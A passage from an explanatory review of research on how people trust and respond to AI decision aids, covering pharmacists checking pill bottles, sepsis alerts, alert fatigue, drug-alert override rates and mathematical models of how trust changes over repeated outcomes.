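Kim and colleagues tested how incorrect reassurance affected 35 University of Michigan students, using a mental-rotation task instead of pills. In each of 60 trials, a student saw a three-dimensional object and had 15 seconds to pick out the same object, rotated, from five images. The student rated their confidence, and the AI then displayed the object it had recognised in the chosen image. The student had 10 seconds to press "I was right" or "I was wrong". After seeing the correct answer, the student rated their trust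 in the AI.

The AI recognised the chosen object correctly in 70% of trials and displayed a wrong object in 20%. In the other 10%, it displayed the original object whatever the student had chosen, which was correct if the student had chosen correctly and falsely reassuring if not. The table compares two kinds of AI error that could follow a student's wrong first answer.

| | AI displays another wrong object | Incorrect reassurance |
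|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time taken over final answer | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Average change in trust | −0.8 points | −7.0 points |
| Confidence in first answer | 42.6 out of 100 | 52.0 out of 100 |

Students had only two buttons to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time. After incorrect reassurance, they kept their wrong answer about three times in four. The average changes in trust differ by 6.2 points, although the paper's text gives the difference as 8.98. Four students never received incorrect reassurance. Students also tended to be more confident in the answers the AI went on to confirm, which may explain a little of the gap, but this tendency was not statistically significant.

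The experiment had no trials without AI, so it cannot show how many students would have caught their mistakes alone. Some of the gap may come from the benefit of seeing a mismatch rather than from the harm of false confirmation.

Accepting the AI's confirmation was sensible overall. If students' first answers were right half the time, then in 100 trials the AI would confirm 40 of the 50 right answers and 5 of the 50 wrong ones, so 89% of its confirmations would be correct. A student who accepted all of them would do well on average but would be misled whenever the AI confirmed a wrong answer.

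*Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kim, Lester and Yang, 2025), a fuller paper in *Human Factors*, compared all five combinations. Incorrect reassurance led to the worst performance and the largest loss of trust. When a person's answer was wrong and the AI mistook it for another wrong object, people did about as well as when the AI recognised the answer correctly, because the mismatch still prompted them to reconsider. The task followed the same steps as the 2023 experiment, so the paper does not show whether the effect extends to pharmacists.

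### Pharmacists with plain advice and with displayed uncertainty

Lester and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a pill-recognition model with 30 licensed US pharmacists. Each pharmacist made 100 checks with AI advice and 100 without, comparing photographs of filled bottles with reference images of the prescribed drugs and accepting or rejecting each bottle. Half the pharmacists saw only four boxes showing whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet) matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the model's certainty. The model analysed each photograph 50 times with random parts of its network switched off, and the histogram showed the probability it gave its identification each time. A tall green bar meant high certainty, and a flat spread of colours meant low certainty.

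The model normally identifies 98.46% of bottles correctly, but the researchers selected images that lowered its accuracy to 79% in the trial. At the model's normal accuracy, each pharmacist would have had to check about 1,360 bottles to see the 21 misidentifications that the trial included among 100. Tsai, Kim and colleagues, who analysed eye movements in the same trial, note in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025) that 79% is above the roughly 70% reliability at which imperfect automation becomes better than none. The model's advice was right for 82% of the bottles, because in three cases it mistook one wrong drug for another and still correctly advised rejection.

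The researchers also set the share of wrong bottles at 24%, far higher than a pharmacist would normally see. The table gives the share of correct decisions. The figures without AI each cover either all the wrong bottles or all the right ones, and come from a different set of images.

| Bottle and AI's advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
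| Wrong drug, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that displaying uncertainty protects pharmacists against wrong approvals, but the evidence is thin. Each group made only 30 decisions about such bottles, so the rates of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions. Neither rate clearly differs from the 81.2% without AI, so the trial does not establish that incorrect reassurance misled the pharmacists. They may have resisted it better than the students because they had not filled the bottles themselves and had not yet committed to an answer.

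The evidence that the histogram helped is stronger for bottles the AI correctly rejected, since each group made 330 of those decisions. However, pharmacists who saw the histogram also rejected more correct bottles that the AI had approved (5.9% against 0.8%). Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more cautious whatever the advice. Greater caution does not explain the results for false alarms, where pharmacists with the histogram rejected fewer correct bottles than those with plain advice. They may have learned to discount low-confidence alerts.

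The display's effect on speed is unclear. After a false alarm, pharmacists took 7.6 seconds to decide with the histogram and 9.3 seconds with plain advice. Yet Tsai and colleagues found that displaying uncertainty made pharmacists look at the original images for longer. They also found that pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled bottle as often with AI as without it, which suggests that they were still checking for themselves. Unhelpful advice made pharmacists look for longer, but 16 of the 18 unhelpful recommendations were false alarms, so this finding provides little evidence about wrong approvals.

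*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports the trust ratings that the same 30 pharmacists gave after each bottle. Those who saw the histogram trusted the AI more by the end. Their average trust over the whole session was also higher, at 76.9 out of 100 against 70.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

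When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, trust fell more among pharmacists who saw the histogram. The researchers suggest that these pharmacists reacted more strongly because the histogram had indicated high certainty. The histogram gave no warning on the bottles where pharmacists most needed one, which is a further reason to doubt that it protects them against incorrect reassurance.

The histogram also lowered trust after some correct advice. When the AI rejected a wrong drug, trust rose among pharmacists who saw plain advice but fell among those who saw the histogram. For 16 of these 22 bottles, the histogram showed a wide spread of colours, indicating uncertainty. Pharmacists seem to have taken this uncertainty as a sign of poor performance.

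### Advice before or after the pharmacist's decision

An AI can give its advice at the start or wait until the pharmacist has decided. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, asked 50 licensed pharmacists to check 100 bottles with no AI, 100 with advice shown from the start, and 100 with advice that appeared only if it contradicted their decision. The researchers again lowered the model's accuracy, from 98.5% to 79%, so that pharmacists would see enough errors. They warn that pharmacists may react differently when errors are rare.

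With late advice, incorrect reassurance takes the form of silence. The pharmacist accepts a wrong bottle, the AI approves it too, and no message appears. The study measured trust rather than accuracy, but its counts of trials indicate how often this happened. The published table lists 798 cases of a wrong bottle that the AI approved and 90 of a right bottle that it rejected. Each pharmacist saw 16 right bottles that the AI rejected, or about 800 in total, so these two counts appear to be swapped. With that correction, the results for wrong bottles were:

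| Pharmacist's first decision | AI rejects | AI approves | Share the AI approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the wrong bottle | 950 | 68 | 6.7% |
| Accepts the wrong bottle | 95 | 22 | 18.8% |

The AI was nearly three times as likely to approve a wrong bottle if the pharmacist had accepted it. Both failed on 1.9% of wrong bottles, compared with the 0.8% expected if their failures were unrelated. Look-alike pills are a likely reason, since 93% of the AI's misidentifications were between drugs of the same colour and shape. The researchers had deliberately included many images that the AI got wrong, so the overlap could be smaller in ordinary use.

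Late advice also produced many unnecessary interruptions. The AI contradicted the pharmacist in 1,031 of the trials analysed and was right in 194 of those (19%). Its advice was right about four times in five overall, but pharmacists were right more often, so most disagreements came from the AI's mistakes.

These interruptions lowered pharmacists' trust in the AI. When it wrongly rejected a correct bottle that the pharmacist had accepted, trust fell by 18.1 points, compared with 16.0 points for the same error when the advice was visible from the start. The drop was only 10.8 points when the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected the bottle, although there were fewer than 30 such cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that pharmacists blamed the AI less for an error they shared.

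Findings are mixed on whether people make better decisions when they see advice before or after forming their own judgment. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after. In another they cite, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, and they rarely changed their minds when it came later.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than its quality. It makes people lose less trust in an AI after the same error if they escape the consequences. Suppose the software approves a wrong bottle twice. The pharmacist accepts the first bottle and later learns of the mistake, but notices the wrong pills in the second and replaces them. The software performed equally badly both times, so the pharmacist's estimate of its reliability should fall by the same amount each time.

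Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) found in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that an automation failure reduced trust more when the person's final answer was wrong. The abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* reports a similar result for the students in the mental-rotation experiment. Their final answers also affected how they judged correct advice, so a student who ignored good advice and then answered incorrectly might trust the AI less.

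Kim and colleagues use outcome bias to explain why incorrect reassurance reduced the students' trust so much more than other AI errors did, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Incorrect reassurance is more harmful than other errors, so a person who cares about results has good reason to penalise it more, whatever the outcome in a single case. Students who followed the AI into a mistake may also have trusted it more beforehand, so their trust had more room to drop. These explanations are hard to separate because the researchers could not assign students to right or wrong final answers.

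In the 2026 pharmacist study, trust also fell less when the pharmacist and the AI had both rejected a right bottle than when the AI challenged a correct decision. Outcome bias does not predict this, because in the second case the pharmacist could keep the right answer. A possible reason comes from Yang and colleagues, who found only marginal evidence that a failure reduces trust more when the person has succeeded without the automation. People may compare the AI's performance with their own as well as looking at the result. The interruption may also have irritated pharmacists, and the pharmacist study could not separate its effect from that of the disagreement.

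### Rare errors and missing feedback

The trial's error rates do not apply directly to a pharmacy, where wrong bottles and AI mistakes are both much rarer. Suppose 150 of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong drug, matching the 1.5% rate of dispensing errors, and the model misidentifies its usual 1.54% of bottles. Assume also that whenever it misidentifies a wrong bottle, it mistakes the pills for the prescribed drug. It would approve about 2 of the 150 wrong bottles and raise false alarms for about 152 of the 9,850 right ones. About half its alerts would be correct, and about one in 4,200 of its approvals would be wrong, compared with one in 31 in the trial.

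If pharmacists responded to each kind of advice as they did in the trial, the results would be:

| Per 10,000 bottles | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bottles accepted | 28 | 13 | 6 |
| Right bottles rejected | 532 | 106 | 593 |

With plain advice, pharmacists would accept 13 wrong bottles. The AI would have wrongly approved fewer than one of these, and pharmacists would accept the rest despite a correct alert. If the AI displayed its uncertainty, pharmacists would reject about 6 or 7 more wrong bottles than with plain advice, but also about 490 more right ones. That is about 75 unnecessary rejections for each extra wrong bottle stopped, which is worthwhile if the error could seriously injure someone but perhaps not if it would do little harm.

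Pharmacists would probably be less suspicious in practice than in a trial where a quarter of the bottles were wrong, so they might reject fewer correct bottles. They might also stop inspecting the bottles that the AI approved. Even if they accepted all of those, only about two more wrong bottles would get through, so the AI would still prevent more errors than it caused.

This conclusion depends on how well the model recognises bottles that people have filled wrongly. If pharmacists accepted every approved bottle and responded to alerts as they did with plain advice, the benefit would disappear once the model approved about 12% of wrong bottles. About 18 of the 150 wrong bottles would then get through with the AI's approval and another 11 despite an alert, roughly as many as with no AI. Look-alike drugs could push the rate towards that level. The model's 98.46% accuracy comes from photographs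 of bottles filled by a robot, which may not make the same mistakes as a person. A pharmacy would need to test the model on filling errors made by people.

Participants in all these experiments also learned after each AI-assisted trial whether their decision was right, whereas a pharmacist who accepts a wrong bottle usually hands it to the patient and may never hear about the mistake. Without that feedback, the pharmacist can't tell incorrect reassurance from a correct approval, so the 7-point fall in trust seen among the students would probably not happen. Trust might even rise, because the AI appeared to agree with a sound decision.

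False alarms are much easier to notice than wrong approvals, because the pharmacist checks the bottle again and finds the right pills. Over time, a pharmacist would see most of the AI's false alarms but few of its wrong approvals, and could come to trust its alerts too little and its approvals too much. None of the Michigan experiments withheld feedback to test this. University of Michigan's *Teaching AI—and Humans—to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (2026) describes a new project on the technology and calls earning trust one of its biggest challenges. For approvals, keeping pharmacists checking once they trust the AI may be harder than earning their trust.

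## How people read and misread alerts

A pharmacist can check an alert by looking at the pills in the bottle, but a nurse usually has to respond to a sepsis alert before any test can confirm it. The nurse's response therefore depends on what he or she takes the alert to mean. People can misread the absence of an alert as well as an alert that the software calculated correctly.

### Mistaking sensitivity for the chance that an alert is right

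If a system "detects 80% of sepsis cases", the 80% is its sensitivity, not the chance that a particular alert is right. That chance was 25% in the worked example of 1,000 patients, so a doctor who confuses the two figures after an alert thinks sepsis is more than three times as likely as it is.

This mistake can lead to unjustified treatment. At an 80% chance of sepsis, a treatment is worthwhile if its benefit to a patient with sepsis is more than a quarter of its harm to a patient without it, but at 25% the benefit must be more than three times the harm. The doctor would wrongly give any treatment whose benefit falls between those limits.

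The confusion can also make the less reliable of two alerts look more reliable. A doctor who judged alerts by sensitivity would trust alerts from the Yang sepsis model (90% sensitivity) far more than alerts from the Giannini model (26%), although the Yang model's alerts are only about a quarter as likely to be right as the Giannini model's.

Experience may correct the mistake. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) argue that people who work with an alarm can form a reasonable idea of its PPV but not of its sensitivity. Staff see which alerts turn out to be right, but they would have to find every missed case to estimate sensitivity. The confusion is therefore most likely when a system is new and staff know only its published figures.

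### Mistaking a risk score for a diagnosis

A risk score reflects how closely a patient resembles earlier patients who had a particular outcome. It doesn't identify the cause of the patient's symptoms. Someone recovering from major surgery may have a fever, a fast pulse and a high sepsis score without having an infection. A doctor who treats the score as a diagnosis may start antibiotics and stop looking for the real cause, such as a blood clot.

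The outcome a model predicts may also differ from the one that matters to the doctor. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a display for teams treating injured children. Its models estimate a child's risk of receiving a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers note that doctors often transfuse patients unnecessarily, while other patients bleed to death before they receive any blood. They therefore had two physicians review each case to decide whether the child had needed blood.

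Doctors can't decide what to do from a probability alone, even an accurate one. Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed nine emergency physicians, some of whom found risk levels hard to interpret. One said of a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" The answer depends on the treatment as well as the risk, because the same medium risk might justify having blood ready but not opening the skull.

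### Treating silence as an all-clear

In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) use the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe, without considering how many cases the system misses. They argue that the resulting harm is hard to detect because, if a doctor overlooks a sick patient when no alert appeared, the incident report will probably describe a human oversight and not mention the AI. Their paper is a theoretical proposal and presents no new data on how often this happens.

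In the worked example, the absence of an alert lowers an average patient's chance of sepsis from 4% to 0.9%. It is much less reassuring when a nurse already has reason to worry. Suppose a patient seems confused and clammy, and the nurse puts the chance of sepsis at 30%. The system gives no alert for 20% of patients with sepsis and 90% of those without it, so the absence of an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The patient's chance of sepsis falls to about 9%, assuming that the system's misses are unrelated to the signs the nurse noticed. That is still more than twice the average patient's 4% risk before the software's assessment, so the nurse should not cancel the check.

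Karraz and Shahin also argue that an AI's silence is harder to guard against than a wrong recommendation. A hospital can make doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice, but when the AI is silent, there is no obvious moment for them to do this. This holds for software that monitors patients continuously, but it is less convincing for the paper's example of a radiologist who receives a "no findings" result on a chest X-ray, because the hospital could require the radiologist to record a reading of every image before seeing the AI's result.

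### The Epic sepsis evaluations

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is an example of how little people can learn from an alert or its absence. In a 2021 evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, University of Michigan researchers found that the model flagged 18% of hospital stays at the threshold they used. About 12% of those alerts were right, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

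About 7% of all the patients had sepsis. The rate was still only 12% among patients with an alert, and still about 5% among those without one.

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital before testing it and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds it did.

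Later evaluations suggest that the second version is better, though most of its alerts are still wrong. In the 2026 study of four health systems, 13% of alerts at Michigan were right, almost the same share as in 2021, but the model caught 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. Sepsis was less common in the later study, at 4.1% of visits. At the earlier base rate of 7%, about 21% of the second version's alerts would be right. This comparison is rough because the studies covered different patients and may have counted sepsis differently. At Tufts, where researchers did not first tune the model to local patients, the share of alerts that were right was within the range of the four other health systems, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to be the main reason that so many alerts are wrong.

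### Probability matching

People who know how often alerts are true can still respond badly. One way is probability matching, which means responding to alerts about as often as they tend to be true, such as answering a quarter of them when a quarter are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

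Matching is a mistake when people cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because a random selection is never better than both answering every alarm and ignoring them all. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them makes the right choice 75% of the time, but one who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

In medicine, matching can do more harm than this figure shows, because missing a danger is usually far worse than responding to a false alarm. A nurse who answered a random quarter of the 128 alerts in the worked example would reach, on average, only 8 of the 32 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged.

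A response rate alone cannot show that someone is matching. If the nurse looked at the patients' charts before choosing which 32 alerts to answer, those alerts might be the right ones. The nurses in San Diego who called a doctor for roughly 55% of sepsis alerts chose alerts this way. To distinguish judgment from matching, a hospital would have to compare how often staff respond to true alerts with how often they respond to false ones.

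Manzey and colleagues tested whether people respond better to alarms they can check. Across four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, they varied the share of alarms that were true (the PPV) from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most participants left many unanswered. They left far fewer unanswered when they could compare an alarm with the underlying data, even if checking took more effort, although the workload from other tasks also affected their responses. Showing staff the readings behind an alert may therefore help them more than telling them its PPV, if they have time to look.

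### Compliance and reliance on silence

A system that often raises false alarms and one that often misses danger should affect people differently. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students sorted items in a simulated production plant with help from a warning indicator. They partly adjusted their responses to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative ones throughout the experiment. The results suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance with warnings and reliance on the absence of warnings. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) developed this distinction further.

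In theory, compliance with alerts should depend on the PPV, which false alarms reduce, and reliance on the absence of alerts should depend on the NPV, which misses reduce. If a hospital raises its alert threshold, for example, staff should answer alerts more readily because fewer are false, but they should also check patients without alerts more often because the system misses more cases.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this prediction with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth's raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers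 told students which kind of error to expect.

The misses affected people as the theory predicts. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its correct alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). They also watched the gauge when the aid was silent, and wrongly accepted its silence in only 5% of the trials where it missed a failure. This shows that people do not always take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. However, these students knew that the aid missed failures and learned after every trial whether their answer was right, and hospital staff rarely have either advantage.

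False alarms had a wider effect. Students whose aid raised them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no aid took to notice a failure. Their joystick control was also worse before any alert sounded, with an average tracking error of 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. The aid that raised false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. They apparently kept checking the gauge, which suggests that false alarms had reduced their reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alerts.

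Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. In Lee and See's terms, such people have low functional specificity, because they let the accuracy of the alerts determine how much they trust the system when it is silent. Another explanation is that the students were preparing for the next alert. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds, so an early look at the gauge might have helped them judge the alert. In that case, the experiment overstates the effect on reliance. Hospital alerts are much rarer, so staff have less reason to prepare for one.

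*The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016) found a clearer separation between the effects of false alarms and misses on behaviour, but not on trust. In a flight simulation with 88 participants, the signalling system was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Lower reliability reduced compliance only when the errors were false alarms, and reliance only when they were misses. However, among participants who faced high risk, the false-alarm rate affected both compliance and reliance through trust, whereas the miss rate did not affect reliance through trust. People may check more after misses because they know they need to, without any general loss of trust.

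These experiments do not show that false alarms always do more damage than misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a study in which the two errors reduced trust about equally when both were easy to spot. It adds that a false alarm may only delay a train, while a miss may kill someone. In another study it cites, an AI that missed a fault while highlighting a sound area did more harm than the separate effects of the two errors would predict.

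Hospitals often accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer patients, but staff may then respond to alerts more slowly, which can cancel some of the benefit. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded quickly to alarms that were right at least 39% of the time but slowly when only 25% were right. The Epic model's alerts were right 13% to 26% of the time in the 2026 evaluations. By contrast, staff who rely less on the absence of an alert have less time for other work but may find some of the patients the system misses.

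### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after people receive many useless or repeated ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways it might arise. Under cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so they miss useful alerts among the useless ones. Under desensitisation, they notice an alert less each time it appears, even if it is informative.

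The two explanations call for different remedies. A hospital could relieve overload by removing uninformative alerts or simplifying the work. It could counter desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a test, and 326,000 warnings about drug allergies and interactions. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

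Much of the evidence favours overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance was a further 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. If the first pattern is causal, extra reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. For example, a clinician who receives 3 reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit on average. With 6 reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to about 7%, and the clinician would act on about 0.4.

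Other results fit the overload account less well. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept them. The study compared clinicians rather than experimentally changing the number of alerts, so those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians may also have ignored repeated reminders because they had already dealt with the matter or had a good reason not to.

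Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitisation by following six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance did not peak at the start and then decline. They contrast this with an earlier study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Their test does not rule out a more general desensitisation. The clinicians typically received thousands of reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to all reminders before the six new ones appeared.

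Fatigue can be mistaken for undertrust. An overloaded doctor may believe that most alerts are right and still miss one that appears with five others. More accurate alerts would restore attention only if there were also fewer of them or the useful ones were easier to pick out.

### Override rates

Hospitals often use override rates to judge whether staff are ignoring alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear while doctors order drugs. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. Where reviewers checked the overrides against patients' charts and guidelines, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

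When most alerts are wrong, doctors with good judgment should override most of them. If 25% of alerts are right and doctors identify every one correctly, they will override 75%. Doctors can also follow an alert's advice after overriding it. Common reasons for overriding a warning about two interacting drugs included "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended". The software records an override even if the doctor carries out the plan.

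One outpatient study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, shows how little we can learn from the override rate alone. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Alerts inappropriately overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
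| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether doctors are right to reject an alert. It should probably remove many of the allergy alerts, as the outdated allergy records in Alabama also suggest, and find out why doctors reject the kidney alerts.

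The share of drug-interaction alert overrides that reviewers judged appropriate also varied, from none to 95% across the studies. Reviewers within a study agreed closely with one another, so the variation probably comes from differences in the studies' alerts and criteria. Five of the 23 studies assessed harm, and Poly and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides increased harmful drug effects in all five.

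### Information and recommendations in trauma care

If people struggle to turn a risk score into a decision, software could organise the patient's information more clearly or recommend an action. Mastrianni and colleagues compared these approaches in an online experiment with 35 clinicians from six US health systems. Each clinician worked through 12 vignettes based on real cases of injured children, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. Each recorded briefing lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish answering.

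Three vignettes had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the important findings as the briefing mentioned them and highlighted abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same display added risk levels and recommendations at the end of the briefing. The researchers simulated the AI so that 9 of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were right and 3 were wrong. The table combines the paper's results with the overall figures in Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*

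| Correct decisions | No AI | Information only | Information and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 55.8% | 56.3% | 64.4% |
| Final answer chosen during the briefing | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Final answer chosen after the briefing | 55% | 65% | 68% |

Clinicians did significantly better with information and recommendations than with no AI, but information alone made no clear difference. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation prompted clinicians to reconsider, as several of them reported. None of the displays slowed their decisions.

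The recommendations may account for only part of the higher accuracy. Clinicians were already more accurate in those vignettes during the briefing, before any recommendation appeared, when the display was the same as in the information-only vignettes. Some of that gap arises because clinicians who corrected an early mistake moved into the later group. But only 15 wrong answers became right after a correct recommendation, too few to explain the whole gap. Chance or differences between the cases may explain the rest. The difference between the two AI displays was not statistically significant.

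The recommendations changed few decisions in either direction. Clinicians who had already chosen a wrong answer corrected it in 15 of 66 cases when the recommendation was correct, and those who had already chosen the right answer abandoned it in 2 of 31 cases when the recommendation was wrong. For a third of the decisions, clinicians had moved on to the next vignette before the recommendation appeared. Earlier advice might have more influence, but it would be based on less information about the patient.

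Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. Several of the 12 thought the advice was too simple for decisions that depend on many factors. Others distrusted it because it could be wrong and they did not know how the developers had trained the system. One surgeon trusted colleagues because their training was familiar, but had no such basis for trusting the AI.

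The researchers told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how many. A clinician who followed every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, compared with the 64.4% they achieved using their own judgment alongside the AI. Ignoring the advice therefore lowered accuracy overall in this experiment, but the clinicians had no way to know that. Showing them the system's accuracy might have helped, although only 3 of the 19 physicians in the team's earlier survey thought a display should include information about the model's performance.

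## How trust changes as right and wrong alerts accumulate

The clinicians in the trauma experiment used the AI for only a few cases and did not know how often it was right. Staff who work with an alerting system for months can learn from its record. To study how people learn this way, researchers have asked participants to rate their trust after every trial instead of once at the end.

### Three regularities

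*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes three patterns from earlier experiments. A person's trust at one moment depends heavily on their trust the moment before. Failures usually change trust more than successes do. Trust stabilizes as people gain experience with the same system.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* summarises an early experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater in a simulated pasteurisation plant. They rated their trust after each trial over three days. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each of two faults. These faults might have had a large effect only because they were rare, so Yang, Schemanske and Searle tested aids that failed much more often.

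The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they thought they had seen before. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and they gave a final answer. After learning whether that answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

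| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When people's own answers were the same, wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. Trust rose more when the aid corrected a mistake than when it agreed with a right answer. Similarly, even an accurate sepsis alert may earn little trust if the doctor is already treating the patient. Wrong advice lowered trust less when people rejected it and kept their right answer, which is an example of outcome bias.

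After 40 trials, average trust was 56.6 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid. The aid's overall reliability had no clear effect on how much a single success or failure changed trust. The less reliable aids ended with lower trust because they failed more often.

Participants varied widely around these averages. With the 70% aid, the standard deviation of final trust was 25.7 points. Average trust was 6 to 13 points below the aid's reliability in all three groups. This suggests undertrust, but the scale ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", so a rating of 70 does not necessarily mean the person expected the aid to be right 70% of the time.

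Trust could not keep changing by the same amounts for long. If each success added 1.6 points and each failure removed 4.3, trust in the aid that is right 90% of the time would rise by an average of about one point per trial, going from 50 to the top of the scale in about 50 trials. A realistic model therefore needs each success or failure to change trust less as experience accumulates.

### The Beta model

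Guo and Yang's model keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. The totals define a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. Its average is the model's prediction:

expected trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different, usually larger, weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent a person's initial attitude toward the system. For illustration, suppose a nurse starts with α = 6 and β = 4, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β.

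| | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| After 8 successes | 14 | 4 | 0.78 |
| After 1 failure | 14 | 7 | 0.67 |
| After 10 more successes | 24 | 7 | 0.77 |
| After 11 more successes | 25 | 7 | 0.78 |

One failure removes more than half of the trust gained from eight successes, and the nurse needs 11 more successes to recover it. In general, the number needed is:

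successes to recover = (failure weight / success weight) × trust / (1 − trust)

Recovery takes longer when trust was higher just before the failure. If trust was 0.9, the same nurse would need 27 successes to recover.

The model also reproduces how trust stabilizes, because each new outcome matters less as the totals grow. If the nurse had seen 90 successes and 10 failures since the start, α would be 96 and β would be 34. Another failure would lower trust only from 0.74 to 0.72.

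After a very large number of trials, the starting totals hardly matter. If the system is right a share r of the time, trust approaches:

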